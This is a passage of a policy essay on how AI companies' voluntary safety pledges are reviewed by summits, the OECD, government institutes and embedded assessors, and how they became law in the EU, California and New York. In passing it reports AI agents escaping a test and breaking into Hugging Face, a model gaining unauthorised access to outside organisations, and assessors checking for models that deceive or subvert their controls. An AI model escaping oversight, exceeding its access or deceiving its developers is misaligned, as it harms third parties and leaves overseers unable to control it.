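4. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

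OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration asks governments to do. It made a new system for monitoring models as they work compulsory for its most capable training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the system adds about 20% to the computing power required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first time a leading AI company has publicly slowed a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

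There are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this. OpenAI had always intended to release Astra, so by following the framework it lost time and computing power but not the product. It had also just had an embarrassing security failure, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the pause in training to that failure. A company under less scrutiny might have interpreted "cannot rule out" more in its own favor. OpenAI also judged for itself both the danger and whether its response was adequate.

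The break-in also showed that a framework that matches safeguards to a model's abilities fails if the company misjudges those abilities, even in good faith. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI then announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans for stronger monitoring, security and alignment research, which suggests that the company wanted to tighten its rules. But a company that rewrites its limits soon after reaching one also has an opportunity to loosen them. Readers can check for this by asking whether the new version would have required at least as much for Astra as the old one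 did.

It is also unclear how much influence the responsible staff have. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Wang and colleagues had earlier found no public evidence that OpenAI gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This was one of the five tests OpenAI failed.

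In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. That June, Anthropic released a successor to the public with more safeguards. It held Mythos back even though, only months earlier, it had weakened its promise about stopping. Companies may therefore show restraint for reasons that have little to do with their pledges, such as fear of liability or of a public disaster, in which case a company that weakens its pledge won't necessarily behave worse.

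### How much the pledges changed

The best evidence that an AI pledge had an effect is the timing of companies' frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the Seoul pledge's deadline, there were twelve frameworks, and no more appeared that year. The increase would probably have continued if companies had been publishing frameworks simply because the idea was spreading, so the timing suggests that the pledge caused at least some companies to publish one, or to publish one sooner.

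The pledge didn't cause all of the frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had written their first versions in 2023, so it required little new from them. Some of the other companies may have been preparing for European rules. A reasonable guess is that the pledge explains some of the nine later frameworks, which include several of the thinnest, such as Cohere's and Naver's.

There is much less evidence that pledges have changed what companies do with dangerous models. The best example is OpenAI's slowdown over Astra, which the company attributed to its own framework. That framework is older than the Seoul commitments, and the parts that applied to Astra would probably have existed without them. The Seoul summit may have made those parts harder to abandon, but OpenAI was still free to add its clause about competitors less than a year later.

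Since 2025, it has become harder to separate the effect of the pledges from that of the law. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and Anthropic has a similar document. A company that improves its safety reporting now may be keeping a promise from 2023 or 2024, or obeying a law.

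## Who reviews the AI commitments

Up to 2025, campaign groups, university researchers and METR did most of the checking of AI companies' promises, mainly using what the companies had published. Governments could have done more at the AI summits, but none of the four so far has been a review meeting like the 1997 and 2002 meetings on Agenda 21. Since autumn 2026, outsiders have also worked inside two companies, where they see much more but can't always publish what they see.

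Five questions help in comparing these arrangements:

1. Who chooses the reviewer?
2. What evidence does the reviewer see?
3. How often does a review take place?
4. What standard does the reviewer apply?
5. What happens after a bad finding?

### Four summits, four agendas

When the Bletchley summit met in November 2023, the White House commitments were less than four months old, so there was little to review. The UK government asked seven leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. At the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China signed the main declaration but not this agreement.

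Nobody formally reported on the testing promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although Politico had reported a month earlier that most of the leading companies had not yet given the UK's testing institute early access to their models. Instead, the companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk and discuss proposals before the next summit. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement.

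The Paris summit of February 2025 had the best chance of becoming a review meeting, because the companies' safety frameworks were due on its opening day. But the French hosts focused the agenda on other subjects, including jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. In their closing statement, governments noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul but did not mention whether anyone had kept them, and they set no shared thresholds. Two private organisations, the Midas Project and METR, counted who had kept the commitments. About 60 countries signed the statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain thought it lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The main new promises concerned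 public-interest projects and AI's use of energy.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused mostly on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These measures are useful, but they have little to do with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. The organisers didn't ask the companies that had missed the Paris deadline to explain why.

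The UK government's web page for the Seoul commitments gives a fair idea of the official follow-up. Its one recorded update, on 7 February 2025, added the names of new signatories and announced no results.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summits so far have been about six, nine and twelve months apart, so they are becoming less frequent as the models change faster.

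### Informality and lapsed promises

The summits have still achieved things that a formal review might not have. The Paris deadline seems to have led some companies to publish frameworks, even though no official was assigned to assess them. Britain and the United States founded their testing institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, where governments also commissioned an international scientific report. Informal meetings are also easier for reluctant governments to join. The American delegation at New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright, yet the United States endorsed the declaration. It seems very unlikely to join a body with the power to review American companies.

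The drawback of this flexibility is that every host starts again. No permanent staff keeps a list of old promises, and a promise returns to the agenda only if the next host wants it there. The first summit had "Safety" in its title, but Paris was an "Action" summit and New Delhi an "Impact" summit. For example, no government had to announce that it was abandoning the shared thresholds ministers discussed in Seoul, because nobody had to mention them in Paris.

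Attendance has also grown as the promises have become easier to accept. Twenty-eight countries agreed at Bletchley that AI might cause catastrophic harm, and about three times as many later endorsed a text about its benefits. I think defenders can rightly answer that a broad meeting is worth having for its own sake, but this justifies the summits as diplomacy, not as a way to review commitments.

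A fixed item on the summit agenda would be a very small burden on the host. Someone would read out which companies had published a framework, which had changed one and why, and then the summit could move on to the host's own priorities. Ministers at the North Sea conferences received a roughly similar list.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. It scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York. Every UN member can take part in the dialogues, whereas the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. The United States voted against appointing the panel in February 2026.

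The Assembly set the dialogue up to share experience and discuss cooperation on non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy. Neither has a mandate to ask whether OpenAI or Zhipu has kept a promise, and the companies did not make their pledges to the UN. The nearest precedent is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which was good at raising subjects, as the dialogue is meant to do, but poor at checking what governments did about them.

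### What companies tell the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. It has eleven actions, such as testing for risks before release and reporting on what a model can and cannot do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which mostly serves rich countries, runs a reporting scheme for it that began in February 2025. It works like this:

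1. An organisation volunteers to take part.
2. It fills in a questionnaire, in its own words, on subjects such as risk testing, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content.
3. The OECD publishes the answers online without auditing them.
4. The organisation can update its answers each year.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part.

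Because everyone answers the same questions, a reader can put two companies' accounts of a topic such as outside testing side by side, but can't rank them. One company may describe its policy in general terms while another gives an example from a single model, and neither has to state how many of its models outsiders tested or how long the testers had. The Commission on Sustainable Development had the same problem with its national reports.

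The scheme could become more useful over time. If a company writes one year that outsiders test all its major models and leaves this out the next, anyone can compare the two versions and ask what changed. But a company can avoid the question by no longer taking part.

### Government institutes and the scientific report

Government institutes are the only reviewers here that the companies neither choose nor employ. The main ones are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both originally called the AI Safety Institute. They test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and their staff can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private reviewer would lack.

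The institutes still depend on the companies for access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It said it reports on assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide when to report them.

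An institute's tests also don't show by themselves whether a company has kept its promises. If an institute finds that a model gives significant help with a cyberattack, whether the company has broken its word depends on the threshold in its own framework and the safeguards it has added. The British institute doesn't certify models as safe and has no power to stop a release. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 also leaves American companies free to release their models.

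The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most durable product of the Bletchley summit. As governments requested, it summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it doesn't grade the companies or check whether they followed their frameworks.

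### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Part of the evaluators' job would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the Joint Commitment, which also calls for outside evaluators.

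Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that it can show the material to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can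 require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

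Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment. In October it described a much narrower right to redact, and whether that makes a difference will be clearer when METR publishes something under those terms.

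A company doesn't have to remove so much. METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The speed of Anthropic's research is more commercially sensitive, which probably explains some of the difference.

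### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, in training, in tests and in use inside the company.
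- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is the least like a review. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says it looks like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down.

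Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, even though it will have access to at least one. If that model turned out to be deceptive, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

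Apollo's agreement has a different restriction. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Assessors may also have to wait to publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company broke a promise, which nobody can exploit and which the public might want to know about before the next release.

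Critics mostly object to the limits on assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a serious complaint about the company. The groups that reported to the Helsinki meetings depended on people who were willing to talk without permission.

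OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so Altman's September pledge remains unfulfilled on this point. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept the vaguer promise in the Joint Commitment, though.

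### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fails on one important point, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

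METR is more financially independent, though, than most accountants, whose clients pay them. It has also published a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". This answers part of the objection Gyges raised two months earlier, but not the part about authority.

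The number of people is also small. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. If Apollo's six people all work full-time, they will put in about two years' worth on a narrower set of questions.

Set side by side, the arrangements have different gaps:

| | Who chooses | Evidence | How often | Standard | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Host sets the agenda | Whatever participants bring | Every 6 to 12 months so far | None | Nothing specified |
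| OECD reports | No reviewer | Companies' own answers | Yearly updates | G7 code | Nothing specified |
| Government institutes | Governments | Models that companies share | Around some releases | Institutes' own tests | Company decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to what the risk team sees | Ongoing | Anthropic's thresholds and METR's judgement | METR can publish, with redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Pilots, some with follow-up planned | Questions agreed with OpenAI | Most can publish, with redactions |

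The column on standards may be the hardest to improve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but an AI assessor often has to work out what the rule should be. That is a good reason to publish the evidence, so that other researchers can disagree.

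In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026) refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged in the letter, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

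## How AI pledges are turning into law

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Less than two years later, on 1 January 2026, California began requiring the largest developers to do both. The Aarhus Convention came six years after the Rio Declaration. The AI pledge was easier to turn into law, however, because California can pass a statute by itself, while a treaty needs many governments to agree.

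When lawmakers turned the pledge into law, they kept most of its terms about documents and added deadlines and fines. But the two American laws covered here leave out the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | May 2024 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
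| Covers | 20 companies that signed | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Public gets | Safety framework | Summaries, where the risks make them necessary | Framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California |
| Government gets | More detail, "as appropriate" | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus details of ownership |
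| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Nobody | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has since enacted a law on similar lines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

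### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it supports a binding law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. It leaves most of the detail to the code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, as the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

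The safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A signatory with a new model has to do roughly the following:

1. Write a framework that sorts each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards for each tier.
2. Give the Commission's AI Office the framework, without redactions, within five business days of confirming it.
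3. Test the model before release and decide whether its risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests.
4. Send the AI Office a report by the release date, with the test results and the reasons for going ahead.
5. Review the framework at least once a year, recording any occasion on which the company did not follow it.
6. Report serious incidents, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five if it causes a serious cybersecurity breach.

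Most of this is more demanding than the Seoul text. Companies carry out the yearly review themselves, but it compares what they promised with what they did, which no AI summit has attempted. The code also bars companies from delaying some outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

But the public may see less than the Seoul companies promised. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

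Nine of the 20 Seoul companies have signed the safety chapter, including xAI, which signed no other part of the code. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Mistral is on the list, but by June 2026 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If its models are advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, it has to give such a framework to the AI Office.

Signatories to the code are also asked to recognise the precautionary principle, which is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The Declaration probably had little influence on this, because European governments had already included the principle in the Maastricht Treaty, which they signed four months before the Earth Summit.

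### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). They may not punish staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. The civil penalty is at most $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025).

In 2024 Californian legislators passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions earlier proposals for a "kill switch" and for third-party audits. An early draft of SB 53 would have made each large developer hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to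 check whether it was following its own safety rules, but legislators cut this requirement. In a later draft they also dropped a requirement to describe testing "in specific detail" and instead asked companies to describe how they "approach" various subjects.

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment have since pledged to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, three years before the abandoned audit rule would have applied. But the rule would also have required a summary of each audit to be sent to the attorney general.

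New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the original text. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier version allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

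New York did keep some requirements of its own. They are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026):

- Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay its running costs.
- The office can require further reports, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report of its own.

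Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework. Older consumer law can be harder to use against such statements, because a regulator may have to show that a safety claim was likely to affect customers' choices.

The fines are small for companies of this size. On Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the European maximum would be $138 million, or 3%. An American fine of $1 million would be about 0.02% and would hurt mainly through publicity, unless a state could prove many violations.

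Unlike the Seoul promise, both states' laws also exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from having a framework, even if their models are dangerous. These companies still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

### The promise to hold back a dangerous model

In the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, companies promised to hold back a model whose risks stay above their thresholds. Of the three later texts, only the European code retains this promise. Its signatories will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks first, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

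Companies still decide what counts as acceptable, but they have to justify the decision to a regulator, which the Seoul text did not require. Meta hasn't signed the code, so it has not made this promise to the EU. The Act still requires it to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order a recall whether or not a company has signed.

Neither American statute forbids the release of a dangerous model. Their predecessors, SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

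The American laws have a less direct effect. An attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise to stop is enforceable for as long as the framework contains it. The company can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Because SB 53 makes a promise to stop enforceable, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to delete the promise before the company has to keep it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their language on stopping between February and April 2026, within four months of the law taking effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic blamed competition and OpenAI's clause about competitors is older than SB 53. But if the law did contribute, it made the most important promise less common.

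### Enforcement so far

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first to test these laws. An escaped OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during tests.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It sent its first requests for information that autumn, covering security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

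That is a rare direct comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure by the same companies about the same incidents. The companies volunteered less than the regulator wanted, but it is not publicly known whether their compulsory answers were much better. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

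On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. The code is clearer, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. The voluntary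 code may therefore cover conduct that the Act does not, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

Others in Europe think the Commission is too slow and criticise how enforcement is resourced, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

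California has moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

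Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety claims and public nuisance. Both legal concepts are much older than SB 53, so even a victory for the state might be little evidence of whether the new law works.

The state laws on reporting incidents might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's, mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An agent that hacked another company without hurting anyone would count only if it had deceived its developer to get around the controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Under the European code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

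### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (*pre-emption*). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the clause. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill, but failed.

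President Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to prepare a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. The FTC was responding to an instruction in the same order when it argued that federal law overrides part of Colorado's AI act. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

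Federal pressure may still have affected which AI laws states were willing to pass. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that comprehensive state AI laws had struggled against strong resistance from industry and discouragement from the federal government. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are narrower.

Politics in Washington has become less favourable to pre-emption. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They seem unlikely to override state laws without replacing them, though some might trade them for strong federal rules. Trump, however, has dismissed as a "hoax" the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and his administration opposes international AI rules.

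If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States, though companies that sell in Europe would still have duties under the AI Act. A federal law that copied the states' requirement would extend it to every state. New York's statute partly provides for this, since a company can meet its incident-reporting rule by following a designated federal standard that is about as strict.

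### Whether the pledges produced the laws

The pledges may have led to these laws by giving legislators tested wording that companies were willing to accept. Alternatively, the laws may have come from campaigners, public fear and legislators who were already working on them, and the pledges may only have given governments an excuse to wait.

The best evidence for the first explanation is in New York's statute. Its findings state that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks as good practice. The legislature built on that practice by making disclosure compulsory because, it found, not all developers were giving the public enough information.

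Some of the laws' wording also appears in earlier company commitments and policies. At the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul, companies promised to protect "unreleased model weights", and New York requires them to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". In California's SB 53, legislators replaced their own term, "safety and security protocol", with "frontier AI framework", the title Meta had given its policy in February 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature's final vote.

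Some of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, also chaired one of the groups that wrote the European code. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of another group, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Ideas could have spread through these experts as easily as through the pledges.

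The Seoul commitments cannot have prompted either SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which already required a written safety protocol, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the British government published the commitments. The companies' own frameworks might have influenced SB 1047, since Anthropic published its first in September 2023, but the bill would then have followed company practice rather than a pledge.

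The records of SB 53 list other sources too. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups behind the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements to a report by experts Newsom had convened. In his signing statement, Newsom justified California's role by citing the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

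There is less evidence that pledges delayed legislation. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. He did not argue that voluntary promises were enough. The federal government fits the theory better, because it answered the incidents of 2026 with the Joint Commitment instead of a bill. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, so it might not have legislated on AI even without the companies' pledges.

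The pledges probably had more influence on what the laws require than on whether they passed. The duties that survived in California and New York are mostly things the leading companies were already doing, while compulsory audits, large fines and the ban on releasing dangerous models were dropped. Similarly, the Rio Declaration's procedural principles became law more easily than its limits on consumption. The drafts of the AI laws don't show why the requirements changed. Legislators may have treated the pledges as a ready-made compromise, or companies may have lobbied against everything else, as they would have done without the pledges.

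The European code is an exception to this pattern because it keeps the rule against going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. It is also the only one of the three texts that a company can refuse to sign.
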